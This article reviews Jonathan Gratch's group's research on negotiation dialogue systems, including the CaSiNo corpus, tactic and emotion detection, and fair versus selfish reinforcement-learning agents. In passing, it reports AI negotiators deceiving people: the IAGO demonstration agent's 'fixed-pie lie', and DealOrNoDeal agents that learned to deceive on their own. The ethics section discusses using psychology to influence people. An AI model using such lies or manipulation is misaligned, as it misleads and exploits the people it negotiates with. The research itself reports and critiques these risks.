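# Jonathan Gratch and colleagues on the CaSiNo corpus and negotiation dialogue systems

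## What is a negotiation dialogue system, and why treat it as social influence?

A negotiation dialogue system is a computer program that bargains with a person in conversation. The program and the person have different interests, neither knows exactly what the other wants, and they talk until they reach a deal or give up. Most earlier research on automated bargaining studied an easier problem, in which two programs exchange complete, formally written offers. Gratch, DeVault and colleagues pointed out in *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans* (2015) that people, by contrast, discuss a few items at a time, hedge and sometimes lie about what they want, and care about fairness and the relationship as well as money.

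Jonathan Gratch is a research professor of computer science and psychology at the University of Southern California (USC). He directs research on virtual humans (computer characters that converse with people) at the university's Institute for Creative Technologies and leads its Affective Computing Lab, which studies emotion in people and machines. On his home page, *Emotion and Virtual Human Research*, he announced a move to Vanderbilt University in fall 2026. Kushal Chawla is the first author of most of the joint papers on negotiation in ordinary language, and Gale Lucas and Jonathan May are frequent co-authors.

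The group mainly wants such systems for training. "Most people typically are bad at negotiating," Gratch told a USC magazine in *Let's Make a (Virtual) Deal*. Firms spend billions of dollars on negotiation training, and he hopes a virtual partner would let people who cannot afford such training practise. He mentions women, whose reluctance to negotiate over salary contributes to the pay gap, and lawyers, since about 90 percent of civil cases end in a negotiated settlement. Business students already practise on each other, but a course has room for only a few rounds, and the partner is usually another beginner. Johnson, Gratch and DeVault, in *Towards An Autonomous Agent that Provides Automated Feedback on Students' Negotiation Skills* (2017), worked on a virtual partner that also tells students how they did.

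Gratch has also worked on assistants that bargain for their users. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), he, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues considered programs that might one day negotiate for households on an electricity grid. Unlike a training partner, which exists to benefit the person it negotiates with, an assistant works for someone else, and that difference matters ethically.

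The group's early systems either avoided free conversation or relied on human help to handle it. In 2015 the Conflict Resolution Agent, an animated character that bargains aloud, depended on two hidden operators, who picked its replies from a bank of more than 10,000 utterances. IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online), which Mell and Gratch presented in *IAGO* (2016), needed no operator. A person bargains with it in a web browser by choosing messages from a menu, moving items around a grid and sending expressions such as anger or happiness. Either side can make a partial offer, which covers some items and leaves the rest open. With menus, the program doesn't have to understand free text, but they leave out most of what people say when they haggle. CaSiNo, the group's 2021 corpus of campsite negotiations, consists of free text.

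### Bargaining over several issues at once

IAGO and CaSiNo both use the multi-issue bargaining task, which Gratch and colleagues call a de facto standard for teaching and research. Two parties try to settle several issues together. An issue may be a stock of goods to divide or one feature of a purchase, such as the price or warranty of a car. Each party has private values for the possible outcomes of each issue, and its score for a deal is usually the sum of its values for the agreed outcomes. If the negotiation ends without a deal, called a walkaway, each party gets its fallback, which negotiation scholars call the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). A party should not accept a deal worth less than its fallback, so a better fallback gives it more bargaining power.

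Whether the two parties can help each other depends on whether they value the same things. Gratch and colleagues use the example of two people dividing some records, lamps and a painting. If both value each item the same way, whatever one gains the other loses, and the bargaining is distributive. If one mainly wants the painting and the records while the other mainly wants the lamps, the bargaining is integrative, because each can give up what matters less and both do better than they would by splitting everything evenly. A task's integrative potential is how far the two parties' priorities differ, and so how much both can gain by trading. Joint points, the sum of both scores, measure the value a deal creates.

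Beginners tend to assume that every negotiation is distributive, an error that psychologists call the fixed-pie bias. They do not ask about the other side's priorities, and they miss trades that would have helped both. But a party that reveals its priorities and learns nothing in return is easy to exploit. Negotiators can also gain by lying. For example, a negotiator with no use for a painting can pretend to want it, then "give it up" and demand a lamp in exchange. The demonstration agent that Mell and Gratch built for IAGO used a related trick called the fixed-pie lie. It pretended that both sides wanted the same things, so that a lopsided split looked fair.

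### A category for systems that influence people

Researchers usually sort dialogue systems into two kinds. Task-oriented systems help users do something they already want done, such as booking a flight, while open-domain systems make conversation for its own sake. *Social Influence Dialogue Systems*, a 2022 survey by Chawla, Shi and colleagues, including Lucas and Gratch, argues that a negotiator fits neither kind well. The survey, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference EACL in 2023, begins with a chatbot that tries to persuade a reluctant user to exercise. The chatbot has a definite goal, so it is not open-domain. But the user does not share that goal, at least at first, so the chatbot is not simply assisting with a task either. A negotiator is in the same position, often with a sharper conflict of goals.

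They therefore proposed a category of social influence dialogue systems, which covers any system whose goal is to change what its users think, feel or do. Researchers cannot observe influence directly, so they measure stand-ins for it, such as the change in a user's interest in exercise after a conversation, or how far the final deal in a negotiation differs from one party taking everything. The conversation may mix talk about the goal with small talk, empathy and self-disclosure, which can help achieve the goal by building rapport.

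To map the field, Chawla and colleagues searched six years of computational linguistics proceedings, several online collections of dialogue data, earlier surveys and the citations between papers. They ended up with 22 datasets in four languages and seven domains.

| Domain | Datasets | Examples of what people talk about |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 3 | Trading resources in Catan; making and betraying alliances in Diplomacy |
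| Multi-issue bargaining | 4 | Dividing camping supplies; terms of a job |
| E-commerce | 2 | Haggling over a price; fending off a scammer |
| Social good | 1 | Persuading someone to give to charity |
| Therapy and support | 5 | Counselling by text message; coaching on physical activity |
| Argumentation | 6 | Court hearings, congressional debates, Reddit threads |
| Miscellaneous | 1 | Steering a chat towards a chosen subject |

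They sorted these datasets by the parties' roles and by the context of the conversation. Roles are symmetric when both parties pursue their own preferences in the same way, as in most multi-issue bargaining, and asymmetric when they differ, as between a therapist and a patient. Fifteen of the 22 datasets are asymmetric. The context is global when every conversation has the same set-up, such as an appeal for a charity donation, and local when it changes between conversations, as the parties' private values do in bargaining. These distinctions are useful to developers because a model may be able to learn from what both parties say in a symmetric dataset but from only one of them in an asymmetric one, and because a local context means that they must give the model the details of each conversation.

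The boundaries of the social influence category are imprecise, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that it overlaps with the two older categories, that their list is not exhaustive, and that they cover only intended influence. This excludes a user who picks up the biases of an ordinary chatbot, although that sort of influence may well reach more people. Their list of datasets is looser than the definition. It includes court and congressional transcripts, which are useful for work on lie detection or argument analysis but are far from any system that talks to a user. It also includes a collection of empathetic conversations, in which it is hard to name what the listener is trying to change.

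Grouping these tasks together also has a more practical purpose. The datasets tend to be small because paid online workers need long instructions before they can take part, and Chawla and colleagues hoped that developers would train models on several similar datasets at once. A survey cannot test that hope, and later writing does not settle it. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems*, treated negotiation as a field of its own. They described its goal as helping people resolve conflicts or reach agreements, which sounds like the task-oriented view that Chawla and colleagues wanted to leave behind. James Hale, a doctoral student of Gratch, kept the social influence frame in *Are AI Negotiators Effective?* (2025) but called the research fragmented and wrote that few studies had produced workable systems. For negotiation, the useful part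 of the category is the observation that a system and its user can want different things.

### How the systems worked before large language models

Chawla and colleagues compared 13 systems. The simplest design maps the conversation so far directly to the next reply, so one network handles both strategy and wording. Other systems first choose a dialogue act, a label such as greeting, offer or disagreement, and then put it into words by composing a sentence or adapting a stored one. Composing allows more variety but is harder to control. Dialogue acts don't capture emotion or small talk, so some systems add labels for these from theories of persuasion. One system replaces labels with latent vectors, strings of numbers that the model learns to use as summaries of what utterances mean.

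Systems also differed in how they modelled their negotiating partner. Eight of the 13 had no separate partner model. Three practised against a simulated user, a model that imitates human negotiators, and two predicted the partner's next dialogue act before choosing their own. In 2022 Chawla, Lucas, May and Gratch tried a more direct form of opponent modelling, inferring the other party's hidden priorities from what they say and offer, but when the survey appeared nobody had yet built this into a complete system. According to the survey, an accurate partner model is essential. An experiment by Johnson and Gratch (2020) gives some reason for caution, because an agent that attended to what users implied showed a better grasp of their perspective but did not achieve better outcomes.

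Developers trained these systems in two ways. In supervised learning, a model learns to reproduce people's replies from recorded conversations. In reinforcement learning, it tries its own replies and receives a reward based on the result, such as the points it scores in the final deal. Six of the 13 systems used reinforcement learning, usually after supervised learning. In the best-known example, which used the DealOrNoDeal dataset, an agent practised against a model that imitated human behaviour.

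These 13 systems are now outdated. Only three used a pretrained language model, and the most advanced of those models was GPT-2, from 2019. Current negotiating agents are mostly large language models that take instructions in plain language and don't need separate components for dialogue acts or templates.

### Why imitating people is not enough

The survey's main criticism of supervised learning is that a model trained to imitate people learns to behave like an average person, and average people negotiate poorly. This criticism does not depend on the technology of 2022, because more data of the same kind would only make the imitation more accurate. The survey cites little evidence that people negotiate poorly, only a book about women's reluctance to negotiate and an article in a military journal on negotiating in the Middle East. The research that Gratch and colleagues drew on in 2015 is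 more relevant, since it showed negotiators missing efficient deals even when all the information was public.

The objection is serious for teaching, because a student who practises with an average negotiator is no better off than one who practises with another beginner in class. It matters little for a simulated user, because the developer wants a faithful imitation of ordinary people, including their mistakes. Chawla and colleagues themselves recommend simulated users for testing.

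Reinforcement learning doesn't limit a model to imitation, but Gratch and his colleagues doubted that it would be enough, especially with a narrow reward. An agent rewarded only for its own points isn't rewarded for keeping its partner satisfied. They advised developers to build in what social scientists already know about influence, such as how people's beliefs affect the way they resist persuasion. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) supports that advice. It describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which principles from human negotiation theory still held and warmer agents did better on all the key measures.

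A narrow reward is a problem of measurement as much as of training, and the survey proposes that researchers judge a system on three things together:

- Linguistic performance is the quality of the language. Automatic scores capture part of it, such as perplexity (how well a model predicts real text), and human judges rate fluency and coherence.
- Influence outcome is whether the system achieved its goal, for example the price it negotiated or the weight a patient lost after therapy.
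- Partner perception is how satisfied the other person is, how much they like the system and whether they would deal with it again.

Most earlier studies reported only objective scores, and most datasets recorded nothing about how the partner felt afterwards. Chawla and colleagues argue that a buyer who gets a wonderful price from a seller who now hates them has arguably failed. That claim is too strong for a single sale between strangers, but it is reasonable for colleagues or regular customers. Scores and partners' feelings do diverge in practice. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) reports on a contest in which IAGO agents bargained with people. Some agents gained more points than their opponents, while others were better liked by their partners.

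### Promise, peril and disclosure

Gratch (2021) gave a personal view of the technology in *The Promise and Peril of Automated Negotiators*, published in the *Negotiation Journal*. He wrote that programs developed in close collaboration with behavioural scientists can "detect, mimic, and leverage human psychology". In his account, they can spot novices' common mistakes and simulate the thinking that shapes a human negotiation in order to influence its outcome. The article reviews what this offers to research, teaching and practice. The promise and the peril come from the same ability, since a program that recognises a beginner's mistake can point it out or exploit it.

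The three main worries in the survey are deception, particularly in games and negotiation; emotional appeals in persuasion; and changes in behaviour, as when a system recommends things to its user. The developers of the DealOrNoDeal agents reported that the agents learned to deceive by pursuing their goals, without anyone designing them to.

As remedies, Chawla and colleagues want research to follow the rules of university ethics boards, and developers to study a system's behaviour before release and monitor it afterwards. They also call for better data collection and for systems that developers can explain and control. Above all, they ask for transparency, so that everyone with a stake knows the system's goals, known misbehaviour and risks, and users know what data it collects. They do not ask for users' consent to being influenced.

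These remedies suit a training partner better than an assistant that bargains for its owner. The person negotiating against such an assistant did not choose it, and telling them that it works for the other side does not settle whether it may bluff. People who haggle expect some bluffing. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* (2021) uses negotiation as its test case and concludes that the answer depends partly on such cultural expectations.

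The owners of negotiating agents may not want them to be honest. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) studied when people would use tactics such as lying, withholding information and feigning anger. According to USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020), people were more likely to use deception when a bot did the negotiating.

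## What does CaSiNo contain, and what did it show about how people bargain?

CaSiNo, short for Camp Site Negotiations, is a collection of 1,030 typed conversations in which two people divide extra camping supplies. Its designers wanted richer talk than earlier datasets offered, but with outcomes they could still score.

The best-known of those earlier datasets was DealOrNoDeal, for which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 conversations between paid online workers. Each pair divided five to seven books, hats and balls, and each person saw a private list of what the items were worth. Each person's items added up to 10 points, which made scoring easy. But nobody had a reason to want an item beyond its points, so there was little to say about it. Conversations averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) complain in *CaSiNo*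 that most of them are little more than an exchange of offers, such as "i want the ball and 2 books". Workers also had little financial reason to say more, since they earned 15 cents a conversation plus 5 cents for a perfect score.

A dataset that He He and colleagues published in 2018 has the opposite problem, because the talk is varied but the deals are hard to judge. Buyers and sellers haggle over the price of a product, and a deal may also include free delivery or an accessory, which makes it hard to say how well someone did. A training system has to be able to judge a student's deal, so CaSiNo keeps the fixed items and points of DealOrNoDeal but lets people give reasons for wanting the items.

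### From the first survey to the final rating

The 846 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They first gave their age, gender, ethnicity and education, then took two personality tests. The first, Social Value Orientation, classifies people as prosocial (inclined to cooperate) or proself (inclined to look after themselves). It classified 463 participants as prosocial and 364 as proself, and could not classify the other 19. The second was a ten-question version of the Big Five test, which measures traits such as extraversion and agreeableness.

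Participants then watched a video tutorial about two art collectors, which encouraged them to open with high offers, discuss preferences, express emotion appropriately and back up their demands with personal needs. Chawla and colleagues wanted to give models better negotiators to imitate, so CaSiNo does not record how untrained people bargain.

The participant then received a random priority order for food, water and firewood, and wrote a reason for each. One person had arthritis and needed to keep warm, another took medicine that required plenty of water, and a third had two hungry teenage sons. The instructions explained that the campsite had already supplied the basics, so that ranking water last would not seem absurd.

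The software then paired the participant with another at random. The two took turns writing messages, at least 10 in total, and could add emoticons for happiness, sadness, anger and surprise. When they agreed, one entered the deal in a form, and the other could accept it, reject it or walk away. Afterwards, each rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent.

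There were three packages of each item. A package was worth 5 points to a participant who ranked that item first, 4 if they ranked it second and 3 if they ranked it last, so one person could score at most 36. Participants earned $2 for about 20 minutes' work, plus 8.33 cents a point. If someone walked away, each person got 5 points, the value of a single top-priority package. Almost any deal was better than that, and only 36 of the 1,030 conversations ended in a walkaway.

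The conversations average 11.6 utterances, each averaging 22 tokens (words or parts of words), and are much longer than those in DealOrNoDeal. The participants were all in the United States and took part in more than two conversations each on average, so the corpus includes fewer people than its size suggests.

### Working through one deal

In the sample conversation that Chawla and colleagues print, participant P1 ranks water first, food second and firewood last, and participant P2 ranks food first, firewood second and water last.

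P1 opens by asking what P2 would like. P2 names firewood, because their group enjoys big fires. P1 doesn't care much for fires and would rather have water. P2 answers that "Water is a little important to us too" and suggests more food as a replacement, then offers P1 all the water in return for all the food. P1 refuses, with a frowning face, because food keeps up the group's morale. P2 then points out that P1 didn't care about fires, and proposes the deal they both accept, in which P1 gets three water and one food, and P2 gets two food and three firewood.

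The table compares this deal with a split that pays no attention to priorities. Each split lists P1's packages first.

| | Worth to P1 | Worth to P2 | Deal they made | Split that ignores priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 5 | 3 | 3 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Food | 4 | 5 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Firewood | 3 | 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Points | | | 19 and 22 | 16 and 19 |
| Joint points | | | 41 | 35 |

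Each person gets three points more from the deal they made. They could have reached the highest possible total, 42, by also giving P2 the last package of food, which was worth 5 points to P2 and 4 to P1. But P2 would then have had 27 points and P1 only 15, and the joint total does not measure how fairly the points are divided.

P2 also seems to have bluffed. Before the chat, P2 ranked water last, explaining "We don't drink water that often," but then claimed to need it and traded it away for food. P1, who had been open about not wanting firewood, got the lower score.

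The maximum of 42 applies to pairs with high integrative potential. If two people have identical priorities, each package is worth the same to both, and their total is 36 however they divide the supplies. If their rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring priorities, the potential is medium, and they can reach 39 by giving each item to whoever values it more. Any other difference makes 42 possible. With random rankings, about half of all pairs should be in this last group and only a sixth should have identical priorities, so in most CaSiNo negotiations the participants can raise their combined score by trading. The gains are small, though, because a split that ignores priorities averages 36 points at every level. A perfect trade therefore adds at most six points, or 50 cents between the two participants.

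### Nine labels for what people said

Three researchers from the project labelled the 4,615 utterances in 396 of the conversations by tactic, and an utterance could have several labels. They marked 1,455 utterances, almost a third, as non-strategic. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Strategy | Example from the corpus | Utterances | Alpha |
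|---|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial** | | | |
| Small talk | "Hello, how are you today?" | 1,054 | 0.81 |
| Empathy | "Oh I wouldn't want for you to freeze" | 254 | 0.42 |
| Coordination | "Let's try to make a deal that benefits us both!" | 579 | 0.42 |
| No need | "We have plenty of water to spare." | 196 | 0.77 |
| Asking for preferences | "What supplies do you prefer to take the most of?" | 377 | 0.77 |
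| **Proself** | | | |
| Undervaluing the partner's needs | "Do you have help carrying all that extra firewood?" | 131 | 0.72 |
| Appealing to fairness | "That would leave me with no water." | 439 | 0.62 |
| Own need | "I can't take cold and would badly need to have more firewood." | 964 | 0.75 |
| Others' need | "we got kids on this trip, they need food too." | 409 | 0.89 |

The researchers agreed so poorly on the empathy and coordination labels that they left both out of their analysis. The omission matters because coordination includes proposing a trade, which is how negotiators create value in this task. The agreement figures for the other labels are also less reliable than they look, because the researchers calculated them on only 10 conversations, or about 120 utterances. At the rates in the table, only three or four of those utterances would be labeled as undervaluing the partner's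 needs.

Chawla and colleagues class a request for the children's food as selfish, citing research that people who negotiate on behalf of others bargain more rigidly. But they applied the label broadly, counting P2's remark that "we" like big fires as others' need. The scheme also has no label for lying. The researchers marked P2's doubtful claim about water as coordination, so CaSiNo's labels can't be used to measure how often people bluffed or whether bluffing helped them.

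### Which tactics went with better results?

People who scored more points tended to be more satisfied with the outcome (a correlation of 0.376, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and to like their opponent more (0.276). Both correlations are moderate, and points account for only about 14 percent of the variation in satisfaction, so it makes sense to measure feelings separately, as the group recommends in its survey. Some participants with poor scores were content because they thought their partner's reasons were better. Satisfaction and liking were much more closely related (0.702), so both ratings may largely reflect a general impression of the conversation.

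Joint points rose with integrative potential (correlation 0.425). Splits that ignored priorities would average 36 joint points at every level of integrative potential, so this correlation is good evidence that people found trades. It cannot show that the tutorial helped them, because everyone watched it.

The correlations for individual tactics are much weaker. Small talk correlated with slightly higher satisfaction and more liking on both sides, but not with points. When people said they did not need an item, their partners were slightly more satisfied and liked them slightly more. Undervaluing the partner's needs correlated with lower ratings from the partner, but it also had no relation to points.

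Appeals to fairness had the most consistently bad associations. People who made more of them scored fewer points, as did their partners, and both sides were less satisfied and liked each other less. Arguments from others' needs also went with worse ratings on both sides. Chawla and colleagues write that these arguments went with fewer points for the person making them, too, but in their full results that correlation is only −0.045 and is not statistically significant. The arguments were correlated with fewer points for the partner (−0.174) and for the pair as a whole (−0.176).

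Asking about the partner's preferences did not correlate significantly with any outcome, even though negotiation teachers recommend it and the tutorial encouraged it. Asking may be useless without a truthful answer, or people may learn enough from what their partners volunteer, as P2 did when P1 mentioned not caring for fires.

Even the strongest of these correlations, −0.196 between appealing to fairness and liking one's opponent, accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in liking. Chawla and colleagues tested 49 combinations of tactic and outcome, and two or three would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The weakest results, such as the one for saying that an item isn't needed, therefore deserve little confidence.

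The bigger problem is that the direction of cause and effect is unclear. People say things like "That would leave me with no water" after receiving a bad offer. If the talks then go badly, the offer may be to blame rather than the complaint. Hard talks may also last longer, which gives people more chances to argue. Chawla and colleagues found that integrative potential did not explain the pattern, but other sources of difficulty, such as a stubborn partner, still could.

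The two sides also tended to use the same tactics. The more one person made small talk, the more the other did (a correlation of 0.769), and the same held, less strongly, for every other tactic. Chawla and colleagues suggest that an automated negotiator could match prosocial behaviour and avoid matching proself behaviour. The idea is sensible, but the corpus cannot show that it works. Testing it would require an agent that uses different tactics with randomly chosen partners.

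### Teaching a model to spot the tactics

An agent has to recognise tactics before it can respond to them. To detect them, Chawla and colleagues used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their simplest version trained a separate copy of BERT for each of the seven remaining labels. It did badly on the rare labels, because a model that sees few examples of a tactic can do well in training by always predicting that the tactic is absent.

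Their better design shared one copy of BERT between all the labels and gave each label its own attention layer, a component that learns which words matter for that label. They also trained BERT further on the unlabelled conversations and showed it the utterances with tactics twice as often. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, rose from 58.5 to 68.3. Small talk was already easy to detect, and its score barely improved. The score for saying that an item isn't needed rose from 16.4 to 46.2, and the score for undervaluing the partner's needs rose from 20.4 to 47.3. Sharing BERT helped only with the separate attention layers, because without them the average was slightly lower than when each label had its own copy of BERT.

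This was a respectable result for 2021, but scores below 50 on the two rarest tactics are too low to use for giving students feedback. Researchers would now normally use a large language model for a task like this.

### What emotion adds

In a follow-up, *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues*, Chawla, Clever and colleagues (2021) tested whether the emotions people expressed could predict their ratings. They measured emotion by counting emoticons, looking up words in lists that link words to feelings, and using a version of T5, another Google language model, trained to recognise emotions in Twitter posts.

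Chawla told USC writer Lewis (2023), in *Let's Make a Deal*, that emotional expression during a negotiation helped to predict the ratings "above and beyond" the participants' demographics and personality, which surveys had measured beforehand.

Chawla, Clever and colleagues (2024) published a journal version as *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents for Improved User Satisfaction and Partner Perception*. Chawla told Lewis that the natural next step was to build these emotional measures into a dialogue system. For such a system, detecting anger in the third message would be far more useful than detecting happiness when someone accepts a good deal, because that happiness is a reaction to the outcome and comes too late for the system to use.

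The emotion recogniser was also a weak point. In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, including Chawla and Gratch, used the same version of T5 on arguments between buyers and sellers. It classified "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy. When they replaced T5 with GPT-4o, emotion explained an average of 25 percent of the variation in people's feelings, up from 11 percent, and better prompts raised this to 27 percent.

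Rakshit and colleagues suggest that emotion matters more in disputes, because it explained more than 40 percent in some of their analyses, while recognised anger explained 5 percent in the CaSiNo work. They are probably right, but the two figures come from different emotion recognisers as well as different types of conversation. With T5, the recogniser used for CaSiNo, the average for disputes was only 11 percent, so T5 may be partly why emotion explained so little in CaSiNo.

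### Friendly strangers in one country

CaSiNo's conversations are unusually good-natured. Many participants said they enjoyed the task, and some welcomed the chance to talk to someone during the pandemic. The researchers also removed conversations in which someone swore, disconnected, made little effort or discussed the task itself. This was reasonable, but it may have removed some of the angriest exchanges. The friendly tone, the small bonus and the lack of any future relationship between participants make the corpus a poor guide to negotiations in which people have a lot to lose.

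CaSiNo is an even poorer guide to disputes. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) adapted its set-up for a dispute over a basketball jersey that a buyer says is the wrong one. About 18 percent of these conversations ended without agreement, compared with 3.5 percent in CaSiNo, although participants lost part of their bonus if they walked away. Hale and colleagues explain that people making a new deal can usually go elsewhere, while people in a dispute already have a relationship that has gone wrong. Anger tends to win concessions when people are making a deal, but provokes retaliation in a dispute. An agent that learned from CaSiNo how to respond to anger could easily make a dispute worse.

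KODIS, whose participants came from more than 75 countries, also gives some idea of what CaSiNo loses by recruiting only in the United States. Hale and colleagues trained a statistical model on American pairs to predict people's feelings about the result from the emotions in the conversation. The model explained about 24 percent of the variation in those feelings among other American pairs, but only 5 percent among South African pairs. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-4o, which labelled the emotions, had misread the South Africans or whether emotions work differently in South African negotiations.

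## Does an agent do better by being selfish or by being fair?

CaSiNo's correlations suggest that friendly talk goes with happier partners, but only an experiment can show which kind of negotiator does better. Chawla, Ian Wu, Yu Rong, Lucas and Gratch ran one in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023). They trained six agents, rewarding three only for their own points and the other three also for an even split, and had each agent negotiate with about 100 people.

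The experiment uses DealOrNoDeal, in which two parties divide books, hats and balls, rather than CaSiNo. Each party can score at most 10 points, and both get nothing if either walks away, so on points alone even a poor deal is better than none.

### Practising on a partner that says yes

Lewis and colleagues, who collected the DealOrNoDeal conversations, also worked out the training method that Chawla and colleagues set out to repair. It has three steps:

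1. Train a model to imitate the human conversations, predicting each next word and the final division of the items.
2. Make two copies of this model. One copy will learn, and the other stays fixed and acts as the simulated user.
3. Let the copies negotiate thousands of times. After each conversation, adjust the learner so that it becomes more likely to repeat what it said if it scored above its running average, and less likely if it scored below.

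In their self-play reinforcement learning, Lewis and colleagues kept the second copy of the agent fixed because, when both copies learned, their messages drifted away from human language. They also went back to training the learning copy by imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement.

The learner beat its practice partner by an average of 7.1 points to 4.2. With people it averaged 4.3 points to their 5.0, and about a third of the conversations ended without a deal. The imitation model had averaged 4.7 with people before any reinforcement learning, so the extra training made the average result slightly worse. Lewis and colleagues also had the agent plan ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible message. The planning agent reached a deal in 94 percent of its conversations with the imitation model, but in only 57 percent of those with people. It tended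 to rephrase the same demand at every turn, and many people preferred no points to giving in. Lewis and colleagues recognised that their simulated partner did not capture this refusal to give in.

Chawla and colleagues trace the failure to the data. About 80 percent of the human conversations end in a deal, so a model that imitates them will agree to almost anything. In one of their examples, the simulated user values the one hat at 7 points, each of three balls at 1 and the two books at nothing. The agent asks for the hat and all the balls, and the simulated user replies "deal". The agent gets 8 points and the simulated user gets none. Training against such a partner gives an agent no incentive to concede. When Chawla and colleagues paired two agents trained this way, both kept repeating their demands until the conversation reached its limit.

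The 80 percent figure is probably not the whole explanation, because people usually said yes to offers that gave them something. Lewis and colleagues also mention that there are few ways to accept an offer but many ways to word a counter-offer, so a model that chooses likely words leans towards accepting. If that contributed, collecting more walkaways would not have been enough to make the simulated user respond sensibly to offers.

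### Changing the reward

One remedy was to make the agent's reward depend on its partner's points too. Chawla and colleagues borrowed a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, who published *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* in 1999:

U_i = x_i − a × (x_j − x_i) if the partner scores more

U_i = x_i − b × (x_i − x_j) otherwise

Here x_i is the agent's score and x_j is its partner's. The penalty is a for each point the agent is behind and b for each point it is ahead.

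Fehr and Schmidt designed the formula to describe people, many of whom will give up money to avoid an unequal result. They assumed that b is never larger than a, since people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They also kept b below 1, because at b = 1 someone who is ahead would be willing to throw away a dollar just to narrow the gap, which they found very implausible. At b = 0.5, someone who is ahead would be equally happy to keep a dollar or give it to the other person.

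Chawla and colleagues used this description of people as a reward for training agents. They set a = b = 0 for selfish agents, so that only the agent's own points count, and a = b = 0.75 for fair agents. The table shows both rewards for three possible deals.

| Agent's and partner's points | Selfish reward | Fair reward | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
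| 7 and 10 | 7 | 4.75 | 17 |

In the first deal the agent is six points ahead and loses 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. In the last it is three points behind and loses 2.25.

"Fair" therefore means averse to inequality, which is not the same as prosocial. Both parties would do better with 7 and 10 than with 6 and 6, but the fair reward is higher for 6 and 6. When a fair agent is behind, it can raise its reward by giving up one of its own points if its partner loses more than two and a third points as a result.

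A prosocial reward would count the partner's points as a benefit. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used such a reward on the same game in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, adding the partner's score to the agent's own. By that standard, 7 and 10 is easily the best of the three deals. Chawla and colleagues did not test such an agent, so their experiment compares selfishness with a preference for equality.

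Being fair was also harder for the agents than the formula suggests, because the partner's values are private in DealOrNoDeal and a fair agent has to guess from the conversation which division would be equal. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt analysed, everyone knew how the payoffs worked.

### Changing the practice partner

The other remedy keeps the same reward but replaces the agreeable simulated user with a stubborn one. If a practice conversation reached 20 utterances without a deal, Chawla and colleagues counted it as a walkaway and gave both sides zero points. An agent that never concedes will often end up with nothing against a stubborn partner, so it should learn that conceding earns more points. They already had such a partner in the selfish agent produced by the standard method.

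The researchers trained six agents, one for each combination of two rewards and three practice partners (the imitation model, a selfish agent and a fair agent). All six started from the same imitation model and went through nearly 16,000 practice negotiations, so extra practice cannot explain the differences between them. The "wisely" selfish agent in the paper's title had the selfish reward and the selfish practice partner.

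A 20-utterance limit only roughly imitates a person losing patience. Conversations with people averaged fewer than nine utterances even for the standard selfish agent, and people could leave after a single turn. Training with the limit taught agents that refusing indefinitely leads to a poor result, but it didn't teach them how quickly a real person will give up.

### How the six agents did with people

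The human partners were English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each took a short tutorial and negotiated once, with an agent chosen at random. They received $2 for about ten minutes, and 15 of them won $10 in a lottery that favoured those who performed well and made an effort. Most probably had little money at stake over any one item.

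The table covers all 583 conversations, with a walkaway scored as zero points. People rated how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked the agent on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Reward and practice partner | Human points | Agent points | Joint points | Walkaways | Satisfaction | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, imitation model | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 5.2% | 4.24 | 3.87 |
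| Fair, fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 11.91 | 6.0% | 4.33 | 3.79 |
| Fair, selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 5.2% | 4.23 | 3.87 |
| Selfish, imitation model (standard) | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 19.8% | 3.63 | 2.93 |
| Selfish, fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 24.4% | 3.49 | 3.01 |
| Selfish, selfish agent ("wisely" selfish) | 6.18 | 5.90 | 12.09 | 9.7% | 3.96 | 3.50 |

The two selfish agents that had practised on softer partners did worst. In one conversation in the appendix, for example, the agent valued the book at 8 points and the hat at 2, and the person offered it the book, keeping the hat and the balls "to make sure we both get 5". The offer was worth 8 of the agent's 10 possible points, but the agent kept asking for the hat as well. The person walked away, and both got nothing.

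Among negotiations that ended in a deal, selfish agents averaged 6.79 points and fair agents 6.28, a statistically significant difference. The advantage disappears when walkaways are included.

### Is the "wisely" selfish agent superior?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that the "wisely" selfish agent outperforms the others and learns to create value for both sides. They rewarded this agent only for its own score, but they found no significant differences among the agents' own scores. It scored slightly less than two of the three fair agents, and less than the people it negotiated with. Compared with the standard selfish agent, it raised joint points by about 1.8, of which people received about 1.5.

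Its lead over the fair agents in joint points is also too small to rely on. The best fair agent is only 0.18 points behind, while the standard error (a measure of how far an average might be off by chance) is more than 0.4 for each of them. Even the weakest fair agent is 0.7 points behind.

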